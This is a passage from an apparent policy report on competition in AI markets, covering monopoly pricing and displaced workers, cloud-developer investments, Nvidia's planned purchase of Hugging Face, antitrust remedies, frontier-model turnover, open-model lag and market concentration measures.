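### Expensive AI and displaced workers

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, examine how such fees would affect a whole economy. They imagine a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. One part of the economy can use AI, and the rest, which might include care homes and schools, cannot. Firms that adopt AI no longer need unskilled workers, who have to find jobs in the rest of the economy. Their wages fall because so many arrive at once.

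The AI company charges each firm an access fee and a further fee for every unit it produces. The usage fee makes each product more expensive. The access fee reduces the number of firms, because a firm must expect to earn enough to cover it before entering the market. In the model, the number of firms is

N = αY / (σ(F + φ))

where Y is national income, α is the share of it that households spend on the AI-using industry, σ measures how readily customers switch between products, F is a firm's ordinary fixed cost and φ is the access fee. If the access fee equals the ordinary fixed cost and national income stays the same, half the firms disappear. Customers then have less choice. Since the fees go abroad, national income is also likely to fall.

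The monopolist can keep raising its fees until firms would do better without AI. Suppose a product initially costs $100 to make without AI and would cost $60 if AI were sold at a competitive price. Once other firms adopt AI and dismiss workers, wages fall, and making the product without AI might cost only $90. The monopolist can then raise its fees until making the product with AI costs about $90. Customers save only $10 of the $40 that the technology could have saved them, and they save it only because wages fell.

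In many economic models, expensive machines protect workers' jobs because employers have a reason to keep hiring people. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, however, each firm adopts AI either completely or not at all, so a small price rise does not lead it to take its workers back, but does make its products more expensive for them. For example, an office worker who earned $20 an hour might now earn $16 in a care home. If cheap AI reduces the cost of living by 10 per cent, the new wage buys what $17.80 used to buy. If a monopolist's fees limit the reduction to 2 per cent, it buys only what $16.30 used to buy. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm", because the worker loses once from the arrival of AI and again from its high price.

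Their analysis also implies that if a government caps only the usage fee, the monopolist can raise the access fee instead, because AI is still worth as much to the firms that use it. The government would have to control both fees and help displaced workers find jobs in which they are productive.

These results come from a deliberately simple model, not from measurements. In the model, displaced workers do better if the rest of the economy can't easily substitute one kind of worker for another, and a higher access fee may then even raise their pay. The model also assumes that profits go abroad, which fits a country with no large AI developer. Athey and Scott Morton think this assumption may also approximate a country where few people share in the profits of domestic developers.

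Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask what a socially minded AI company should charge, and reach a different view of high prices. Using American data, they find that a company concerned with general welfare should charge close to the cost of supplying each unit. But if it cares mainly about labour market stability, it should at first charge even more than a profit-seeking company would, especially if its AI might replace low-paid workers. In both papers, high prices make AI less useful to its customers. High prices protect workers only if they make employers wait to adopt AI, and a monopolist would rather charge the highest price that employers will accept. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

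### Cloud companies as investors and suppliers

An AI developer can have competitors and still depend on one of them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, examines three such relationships. The commission enforces American antitrust law alongside the Justice Department and can order companies to hand over information. The report covers Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion).

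The investors received shares in the developers and rights to some of their revenue. Some also gained exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers agreed to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services, which the report calls circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer agrees to spend $3 billion of it on computing that costs the cloud company $1.5 billion to provide. The cloud company gets a $4 billion stake for a net $2.5 billion, and its competitors lose a large customer.

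FTC staff identified several ways such deals might reduce competition. The cloud company might give its partner scarce computing power and leave other developers short. The partner might find it hard to switch to another provider, because of its contract or because it has adapted its software to the cloud company's chips. The cloud company also sees confidential information about the partner's models, customers and finances. All three cloud companies build their own models, so they could use this information to compete with the developers they finance.

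Whether a cloud company would gain by turning away other developers depends on where their customers would go. Suppose the cloud company makes $200 million a year in profit from serving a small developer. If the developer's customers would switch to the cloud company's own model, turning the developer away would be profitable only if they brought in more than $200 million in profit a year. If they would switch to a partner in which the cloud company held a 25 per cent stake, they would have to bring the partner more than $800 million, or somewhat less if the cloud company also profited from selling the partner more computing power. A stake therefore gives a cloud company less reason to harm the developers it serves than full ownership would, but more than having no stake would.

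Owning part of a rival also weakens a company's motive to compete with it. If a company owns 15 per cent of a rival, every $100 of profit it loses to that rival costs it only $85. The effect can spread when the same few companies invest in many others. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

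The FTC report did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law. The partnerships also gave OpenAI and Anthropic money and discounted computing power, and without that support there might have been fewer frontier developers. The antitrust case against these deals is therefore strongest where they exclude other developers and much weaker where they only fund a new one.

### Bundles and personal agents

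A company might refuse to sell one product without another (tying) or sell them together at a combined price (bundling). In 2023 Microsoft charged businesses $30 a month per user to add AI to its office programs, and Google planned to charge the same. Vipra and Korinek saw the matching prices as a possible sign of a duopoly, and compared adding AI to office software with Microsoft's decision in the 1990s to include its Internet Explorer browser in Windows.

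If an office suite such as Microsoft's already includes an AI assistant, a company selling a separate one for $10 a month has to persuade customers that it is worth $10 a month more than the included one. The bundle may still be a good deal for customers, because an assistant built into their email is more convenient and Microsoft does not have to advertise it separately. Authorities therefore have to judge whether the bundle mainly improves the product or mainly keeps rivals out.

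Vipra and Korinek noted that several developers were offering their chatbots below cost in 2023. A company that does this to drive out its rivals, then raises its prices, may be breaking the law. But new companies often sell at a loss to attract customers, and the cost of running a model may soon fall enough to make a low price profitable. This makes it hard to prove that a company intends to drive out its rivals.

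AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, could make it harder to switch AI companies. An agent might have access to two years of its user's emails, permission to spend money from a bank account, and a record of which airlines the user dislikes. To move to a slightly better rival, the user would have to reconnect their accounts, set new spending limits and put up with mistakes while the new agent learned the same preferences. A law could require the old company to hand over the emails and settings, but some of what the agent has learned may be useless in another company's system.

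The agent may also decide which other businesses get the user's money. Vipra and Korinek saw an early version of this in 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT order groceries through other companies' services. If millions of people tell their agents to buy milk, the company that owns the agents can favour shops that pay it or that it owns. Users may never see the other prices. A shop can't easily refuse to sell through the agents, because it would lose the customers who use them.

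More competition between agents would help with some of these problems but might make others worse. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, warns that when companies make money from surveillance and manipulation, competition can push them to do more of both. If advertisers pay for the agents, the company that learns most about its users may be able to offer the cheapest service. Privacy law would do more to address that problem than having more companies would.

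### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website through which developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and 18 million developers and over 200,000 companies use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). About $11.9 billion of the price would go to investors and up to $1 billion to staff who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

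The two companies sell different things, so the purchase would not remove a chipmaker or a developer from the market. The worry is that Nvidia, which sells more than half of the graphics chips used in AI data centres, would control the site where developers choose their models and often decide how to run them. Nvidia could make models on the site work best on its own chips. If a developer could start a model on an Nvidia chip with one click but needed two days of engineering to run it on a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, most developers would choose Nvidia even if the site allowed both.

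Other chip designers also use Hugging Face to test and adapt their products. They may trust the site less once Nvidia, their largest competitor, owns it, because Nvidia might learn about their plans. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek listed AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon and Qualcomm among its investors, along with Nvidia, so no single chip company could then run the site for its own benefit.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will accept models from every developer and support many kinds of chips and cloud services, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will become the central issue in the antitrust reviews. The promise addresses the fear that Nvidia will exclude AMD's customers, but not the fear that it will serve them badly. A binding version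 would need to specify how quickly the site must support a new AMD chip, and let somebody outside Nvidia check its performance.

Nvidia would also have good reasons to keep the site open. It sells more chips when more companies run their own models, so it benefits from a large supply of free ones. Developers can copy open weights to another site if Hugging Face becomes unpleasant to use, though they would also have to move their datasets, tools and discussions. Supporters of the deal argue that Nvidia's money would strengthen American open models against Chinese ones.

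The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use it against rivals. The source is a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, published by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions accompany a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up, which would be much like tying.

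Nvidia's deal with Groq also shows that a company can get much of the benefit of a takeover without buying the other company. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers, in a deal that UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* values at $20 billion. An authority that looked only at formal mergers might miss such a deal.

The European Union also has an interest in Hugging Face, whose founders are French and half of whose employees work in Paris, according to Euronews' *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty* (2026). But the European Commission's automatic power to review a merger depends on the companies' turnover, not the price. Under the main test, at least two of the companies must each sell more than €250 million a year in the EU. An alternative test lowers that figure to €100 million if the companies also sell enough in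 at least three member states. Hugging Face gives most of its services away, so it could be worth $13 billion and still fall below both thresholds.

The Commission has already dealt with this problem once, when Nvidia sought to buy Run:ai in 2024. Run:ai is an Israeli start-up whose software helps customers use AI chips more efficiently, and its turnover was far too small to require EU review. Italy, however, can review a smaller deal if the deal raises concrete risks to competition and meets certain other conditions, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia Run:AI referral* describes. Italy used this power and referred the case to the Commission, which approved the deal without conditions in December 2024. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 regretted the decision in its *European Commission* statement. It had asked for an in-depth investigation of how the software might reinforce Nvidia's dominance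 in chips.

Nvidia sued the Commission even though the Commission had approved the deal. A few months earlier, the EU's highest court had ruled that the Commission could not accept such cases from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. Nvidia argues that Italy's power is too vague to count, according to CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*. The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026. If Nvidia wins and Hugging Face's turnover is too low, the Commission may find it much harder to review the purchase.

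American investigators were still asking questions when Reuters published its report, and the inquiry may end without action. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

### What each remedy can reach

Blocking the Hugging Face deal would keep one distribution channel independent. It would not make chips cheaper or help a new developer train a frontier model. Other remedies also deal with only part of the problem:

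| Remedy | What it could change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Purchases that would give a leading firm control of a rival, supplier or distributor | Power that a firm gained by growing or through earlier deals |
| Separation | Conflicts of interest when one company sells computing, trains models and owns applications | The advantage of size within each layer |
| Interoperability | The cost of moving from one model or agent to another | The cost of training a competing model |
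| Equal access to computing | Favouritism by cloud and chip companies | Shortages and high prices that affect everyone |
| Public computing | Access for researchers and smaller developers | Dependence on the same chipmakers |
| Utility-style regulation | A monopolist's prices, quality and treatment of customers | The concentration of technical control in one company |

Separation would be the most far-reaching remedy, and Vipra and Korinek treat it as a last resort. They cite as examples the break-up of the American telephone company AT&T and the old law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. A government might forbid investors in frontier developers to own cloud companies or search engines, which would remove the motive to favour an affiliated model. But if the rule had applied from the beginning, it would have prevented Microsoft, Amazon and Google from financing OpenAI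 and Anthropic.

Interoperability is less drastic. Vipra and Korinek compare it with open banking, which lets customers use their financial information with several banks and apps. A business that used a common format for its instructions and data could switch models whenever a rival provider cut its price. Vipra and Korinek also warn against letting a potential market leader control the shared infrastructure. Their warning applies quite well to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which many kinds of developers already use.

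Advocates of equal access cite the legal rule that an electricity company must charge similar customers similar prices. The same rule could apply to a cloud company that sells computing power to its own developers and to their rivals. Equal terms are harder to define when there isn't enough computing power for everyone. If five developers each need 40,000 chips to train a frontier model and only 100,000 exist, an equal split would give each 20,000, and none could train one. The regulator would have to decide who goes first, which would give it a lot of power.

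A public computing centre, like the research commons Konwinski proposed, could avoid some of these conflicts by serving those commercial suppliers neglect, including small developers working behind the frontier. But a budget of $1 billion a year would not pay for even one training run in the $5 billion example, and the centre would probably still have to buy chips from Nvidia.

Utility-style regulation allows a single supplier but tries to control its conduct. In the earlier example, one firm could serve 10 billion units at an average cost of $1.50. If a regulator held the price near that level, customers would in theory pay about half of what four rivals would charge and about a quarter of the monopoly price. The savings from training only one model would go to customers.

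Regulating the price is much harder in practice. The regulator has to know the firm's costs, which change quickly. If running costs fell from $1 to 50 cents soon after the regulator set a price of $1.50, the firm would make $5 billion a year in extra profit. The regulator could instead allow a fixed return on investment, say 10 per cent. But then the firm would earn $1 billion on a $10 billion training run and only $500 million on a $5 billion one, so it would have a reason to overspend. If the regulator set the return too low, the firm might stop investing.

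Vipra and Korinek would also regulate quality. They suggest requiring AI developers to report failures, let researchers examine their models, and spend a minimum amount on safety, much as banks must hold capital against losses. These rules would be valuable if many businesses relied on one model. But a regulated monopoly would still control how the technology develops, and would have a strong incentive to seek its regulators' favor.

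### Slow courts, foreign rivals and small developers

Antitrust cases can take longer than an AI company takes to become dominant. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over its treatment of AMD in the market for computer processors. Mondaq's *Intel saga may finally be at an end* recounts that the EU's highest court sent the case back for reconsideration in 2017, a lower court annulled most of the decision in 2022, and the Commission lost its appeal in 2024. In December 2025, 16 years after the original decision and three years after ChatGPT's release, another judgment reduced a separate fine for the part of the case that had survived.

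Vipra and Korinek conclude that authorities need stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a company's technology long before a court reverses the deal. With those powers, wrongly blocking a harmless acquisition would do more harm. An authority acting early has to predict how a market will develop, and such predictions about AI have often proved wrong.

Governments may also be reluctant to act. Kirkwood found that investigations of Nvidia had largely stalled by December 2025, and that many of the governments involved hoped to build their own AI industries with Nvidia's help. When Reuters asked about the Hugging Face inquiry, a Justice Department spokesperson said the department would continue to prioritise the "advancement of Super Intelligence". The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), on the FTC staff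 report on cloud partnerships, likewise opens with AI's promise for innovation and growth.

Opponents of enforcement say that weakening an American leader would help China. This is a reasonable objection to breaking up a company whose size helps it improve its models, but it applies much less to a rule against favouring one's own products, which would leave the company as large as before. Vipra and Korinek also point out that technology companies have found competition with China a useful argument when lobbying against restrictions.

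The objection also looks different from outside the United States. Suppose an American monopolist overcharges its customers by $30 billion a year, $20 billion of it from abroad. Americans overpay by $10 billion, but the country as a whole gains $20 billion, so an American government that counted only the national total might be content. Countries that import AI would only bear the loss. This is one reason to expect Europe to be stricter than Washington, although European authorities have less power over how American companies are organised at home.

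Enforcement could also hurt small developers. Investors often fund a start-up because a larger company might buy it. Suppose a start-up has a 10 per cent chance of being sold to a market leader for $1 billion, and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is $100 million. If authorities block half of such sales, and the next-best buyer pays $200 million, the expected value falls to $60 million. Some start-ups would then be unable to raise the money to begin.

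The size of this effect depends on the other buyers. If another company would pay $900 million, the start-up's expected value falls only to $95 million, and the leader faces a stronger competitor. Authorities can therefore block purchases by dominant firms without reducing investment much, as long as several companies can afford to bid. If they wait until only one company can, blocking its purchases will reduce investment much more.

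## Is the market for AI models heading for monopoly?

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek expected the cost of training to push the market for frontier models towards natural monopoly. Three years later several companies still compete at the frontier, and the best model seldom stays the best for long. But there are few competitors, and most rent computing power from an even smaller group of suppliers. A financial crash could remove some competitors, and so could AI that speeds up research most for whoever is already ahead.

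### Turnover at the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has the longest record of which AI models have led. It combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. It scores only models with results from at least four tests. Epoch measures turnover by counting the days between a leading model's release and the release of the next model with a higher score.

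GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

A monopolist that replaced its own product every seven weeks would produce the same figures, however. Epoch counts changes of model, not changes of developer. By the scores in its table, OpenAI's models led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. The gap between the leader and the best model from another developer is therefore more informative:

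| Month | Leading model | Best model from another developer | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Grok 4 (xAI) | 2.9 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Grok 4 (xAI) | 3.4 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.9 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1.3 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.3 |
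| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 5.0 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.3 |

The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so OpenAI's five-point lead in April 2026 amounted to about four months of progress. Anthropic closed nearly all of that gap in 47 days. Four different companies held second place at some point during these ten months, which would be unlikely if one company were becoming a monopoly.

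Many of these gaps are too small to trust. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by half a point, although the confidence interval for each score spans at least nine points. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new tests arrive. In its May 2026 figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, which would give Google another two weeks in the lead. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, leads would last somewhat longer.

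### How closely open models follow

A company that wants to avoid the leading developers can run an open-weight model instead, provided one is good enough. Epoch AI measured how far behind the best open models were on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. To make this comparison, Epoch resampled the test results many times and recalculated both models' scores. It treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

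By that fairly generous standard, open models were four months behind on average. The lag rises to six months if the open model's score must be higher. The average gap was 8 points, also about six months of progress at 15 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so open developers have kept pace but have not narrowed the gap.

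Epoch warns that its method may understate how far open models lag, because their developers seem to tune them more aggressively for public tests and developers of closed models sometimes hold back their best work. The analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's stricter figure, the true lag is nearly a year. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use Chinese models through outside hosts, some of which run them badly.

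Other measures of the lag between open and closed models give different figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu AI, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on hacking tasks at six to seven months.

Even if its rivals were a year behind, a monopolist would face strong competition from models as good as its own had been a year earlier. But Epoch AI found that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Open developers limit what the leaders can charge but have not replaced them.

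### What last year's best model costs

Developers usually charge by the token. In November 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens that a customer sent to GPT-5 and $10 per million that the model wrote in reply. These prices are hard to compare over time because the models keep changing. Economists can instead fix a level of capability, such as an ECI score of 140, and each month find the cheapest model that reaches it.

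Open models push this kind of price down. Once a developer publishes the weights, any company with suitable chips can sell access to the model, and competition brings the price close to the cost of running it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that customers paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Since open models lag closed ones by four to six months, this suggests that a buyer who can wait half a year for a given level of capability may save most of the price. The saving on any particular model might be smaller, because the sixfold difference is between averages, and some open models are cheap because they are small.

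The computing power needed for training shows a similar pattern. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model released in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, scores almost the same as GPT-5. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing power to train it. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Its estimate for GPT-4 is firmer, and DeepSeek's V3 beat GPT-4 in December 2024 with about a sixth of the computing power.

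Cheap models that lag behind the best one also limit its price. To use invented numbers, suppose last year's best model is worth $8 to a company for a given job and an open copy of it costs $1, so the company gains $7 by using it. If the newest model is worth $10 for the same job, its developer can charge at most $3, since at any higher price the company would do better with the old one. Without the open copy, a monopolist could charge nearly $10. The developer can also charge more if the open copy lags further behind. If the newest model were worth $30, the limit would be $23.

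### Customers who paid more for less

Nagle, an economist at MIT, and Yue, of Georgia Tech, found that many customers ignored cheaper open models. They studied OpenRouter, a service that lets businesses buy access to hundreds of models through one account and that handled just under 1 per cent of the market. In 2025 closed models processed 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and took more than 95 per cent of the revenue, although they performed only about 10 per cent better on standard tests and open models caught up within three to six months.

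Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers had chosen a closed model that scored worse on the tests and cost more than an available open one, and calculated what they would have saved by switching. The average price on OpenRouter would have fallen by more than 70 per cent. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion in 2025. Other assumptions about the size of the market and the choice of substitute gave estimates from $20 billion to $48 billion.

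A firm that can charge six times as much as an equally good rival faces little competition from it, so the price gap could be evidence of market power. Nagle and Yue mention the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons for the gap, but their data cannot show how much each contributes. Customers may also have been right to pay more, since a cheaper model that scores as well on tests may still make more mistakes in a bank's accounts. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they measured only price and test scores.

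The pattern on OpenRouter then reversed. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), reports that by June 2026 open models processed 69.1 per cent of the tokens. The seven most used models on the service all had open weights, according to NeuronFeed, which cites a report by Mozilla, a campaigner for open software. The lead among open models also changes quickly. Tunguz writes that DeepSeek lost its early lead to models from MiniMax and Moonshot, which later faced new releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent.

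So the loyalty OpenRouter's customers showed in 2025 did not last. But these customers can change models by editing a line of code, and use surges after each launch as they try the new model. People who pay for ChatGPT every month, or whose agent has learned their habits, may be much slower to leave. Token shares also overstate the shift in revenue. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, their 31 per cent of the tokens would bring in 73 per cent of the revenue. That is far less than 95 per cent, but it would still leave the closed developers with most of the money for training the next model.

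### One index, several answers

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent scores 5,200, while four equal firms score 2,500. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

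No developer publishes its share of the whole market for models, but the OpenRouter study allows a rough calculation. The closed models in it came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to MIT Sloan's summary. If these three shared 95 per cent of the revenue equally, each would have 31.7 per cent, and the index would be 3 × 31.7², or about 3,000. It would be higher if their shares were unequal, and slightly lower if smaller closed developers, such as xAI, took some of that revenue.

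The same method gives very different results for other measures and other layers of the industry:

| What is measured | Known shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Models on OpenRouter in 2025, by revenue | About 95% for three developers | About 3,000 or more |
| Models on OpenRouter in 2025, by tokens | About 80% for three developers | About 2,100 or more |
| Graphics chips for AI data centres | More than half for Nvidia | More than 2,500 |
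| Computing power for AI | Two-thirds for three companies | About 1,500 or more |

The figure for computing power comes from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). The 1,500 is a minimum because it assumes that the three companies have equal shares and that countless tiny firms split the remaining third.

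By June 2026 the index for models, measured in tokens, had probably fallen a long way. It would be about 1,000 if the three closed developers shared 31 per cent of tokens equally and seven open developers shared the rest equally. That split is hypothetical, but any plausible one shows much less concentration than in 2025. A regulator could therefore call the same website competitive or highly concentrated, depending on the year and on whether it counted tokens or dollars, but would find the chip market concentrated in either case.

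The HHI also treats firms as independent, so it leaves out the stakes that cloud companies hold in the developers they supply. It measures only current market shares, so a market with a high score may still be contestable if DeepSeek or Moonshot can take the leaders' customers within a few months.

### The price of staying in

The amount of money now going into AI is the best reason to expect the number of frontier developers to shrink. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres for AI between 2025 and 2032, according to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*. That is 3.63 per cent of the country's output each year, compared with 2.24 per cent a year for railway building between 1870 and 1890.

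Spending on this scale favours companies that can lose money for years. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) compares the industry to cloud computing, where several companies may succeed but only those able to keep investing enormous sums can compete. It argues that as models become more alike, size, distribution and access to finance matter more than small differences in intelligence. The newsletter Interconnects predicts a frontier oligopoly resembling today's cloud market, but expects open models to create more value overall, spread across many more companies.

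Both forecasts describe an oligopoly, not a monopoly. A natural monopoly depends on training costs growing faster than sales, and so far sales have grown quickly too. If the industry's revenue can support three training programmes at today's costs, it can support three at ten times the cost once revenue has also grown tenfold. This no longer holds if developers must pay the higher costs years before the revenue arrives.

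### A crash that leaves the rich firms standing

Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator worries about the gap between AI investment and revenue. Interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, he compared J.P. Morgan's forecast of $5 trillion in investment by 2030 with annual revenue in the tens of billions. A 10 per cent return on $5 trillion would require $500 billion a year in profit. Ramzanali accepts that he could be wrong if businesses adopt AI, and pay for it, faster than he expects.

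A crash would hurt some companies more than others. Fortune (2026) points out that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of the boom out of their own profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling shares or finding rich backers. *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, a Common Dreams opinion article hostile to the industry, cites a net loss of $80.7 billion and $657 billion in infrastructure deals from Anthropic's filing to go public. Anthropic cannot cancel $498 billion of those deals, even if it never uses the computing power. Spread evenly over ten years, for example, that would be about $50 billion a year.

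Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could use a crash to absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. Anthropic, for example, has promised payments to companies including Microsoft and Amazon. If it could not pay, it might have to offer them shares or sell itself to one of them. Competition authorities are also more lenient about mergers when the target would otherwise close, so in a crash they might allow a purchase that they would normally block.

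A merger raises the HHI, the usual measure of market concentration, by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If five developers have 20 per cent each, the index is 2,000, and a merger of two of them raises it by 800. But if a cloud company with almost no model sales bought one of the five, the index would barely change, even though the developer would now belong to its supplier. A crash that led to such purchases could therefore concentrate control of AI considerably with little change in the model market's HHI.

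Railways are the usual precedent. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage by the early 1900s, and traces the consolidation to the Panic of 1873. The process took some 30 years and included further panics in 1893 and 1896, so one crash may not be enough to concentrate the AI market. Seven such groups might give a national HHI of only about 600, but a farmer whose town had one line still faced a monopoly. Similarly, a business that can use only the model its cloud provider offers may gain little from the existence of five developers.

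A crash could also help new developers by making second-hand chips and half-empty data centres cheap. Princeton CITP suggests that open models might remain useful after an AI bust, as track did after the railway bust. People could keep running a bankrupt developer's weights indefinitely. But chips go out of date much faster than track, and somebody would still have to pay to train the next model. Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that shared investments also make a crash harder to contain, because one company's failure would damage the others that own part of it.

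Wheeler and Ramzanali draw similar lessons. Ramzanali sees a crash as a chance to reform the technology industry and wants lawmakers to write their plans beforehand. Without them, a government trying to save jobs and pensions during a crisis would probably welcome whichever rich company offered to buy the failed firms.

### When a lead grows by itself

Rivalry could also end if one developer gets too far ahead for the others to catch up. If a company's AI can do much of its researchers' work, a better model will help it build the next one sooner. Its competitors, with worse models, will get less help from theirs.

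Whether this leads to monopoly depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose an improvement worth 10 points lets the AI find another 5 points' worth, which then leads to 2.5 more, and so on. The total levels off at 20 points. A rival that begins with an improvement worth 8 points ends up with 16, so the leader's advantage doubles from 2 points to 4 and then stops growing. The feedback helps the leader, but the company still needs new ideas from people to keep improving.

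If each round instead adds at least as much as the one before, progress sustains itself until the company runs out of something else, such as chips or time for experiments. Starting first then matters far more. If a self-improving AI doubles its abilities every three months, a rival three months behind will always have half the leader's ability. If the doublings speed up, that fraction will keep shrinking.

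The frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and Epoch reports a similar acceleration in the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with heavier use of training that rewards successful attempts. All the leading developers adopted these methods, so faster progress across the industry is weak evidence that any one company's lead is helping it pull further ahead.

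A self-reinforcing lead should instead produce a widening gap between the leader and everyone else. The gap between the top two developers showed no such trend from August 2025 to June 2026. It shrank to almost nothing in February, grew to five points in April and nearly vanished again in June. The lag of open models lengthened from three months to four, but the difference is small and the two figures come from separate analyses.

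But when progress is faster, the same delay leaves competitors further behind. A four-month lag meant a gap of less than 3 points at the old pace and means a gap of 5 at the new one. If the pace doubled again, the gap would be 10 points. As in the pricing example above, the leader could then charge more, even though its competitors were still only four months behind.

Public test scores may not show the early stages of a monopoly either. A company whose AI was speeding up its own research would have a reason to keep its best model to itself, as Davidson and Hadshar fear a single project would. To detect this, outsiders would need to know how good the company's internal models were and how many of its chips it was using for research rather than customers. If a company stopped selling its best model and accepted lower revenue to free up chips, that would be a stronger warning than a good test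 score.

The need for chips would also slow such a company down, because thousands of automated researchers need a great deal of computing power to run and to test their ideas. A developer that rents its chips could grow only as fast as its suppliers allowed, and a supplier that owned part of a competitor might be reluctant to provide more. A developer that owned its data centres would face fewer limits. A self-reinforcing lead is therefore more dangerous if computing power is already concentrated, and a crash that led cloud companies to take over the independent developers would increase the danger.

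### How to tell a commodity from an oligopoly

Gahntz argues that the market's structure is still unsettled and that governments should prepare for several outcomes. Big AI is the only one of his four scenarios in which the frontier developers earn enough to justify what investors are paying for them.

Of the two uncertainties behind the scenarios, the interchangeability of models is easier to observe than the capital needed to build one:

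| What to watch | If models are becoming a commodity | If the leaders are keeping an oligopoly |
|---|---|---|
| The price of the best model | Little more than that of the second best | Several times as much, year after year |
| Customers' behaviour | They move to a cheaper model of equal quality within weeks | They stay, even when their own tests favour the rival |
| Open models on private tests | A few months behind | Further behind with each generation |
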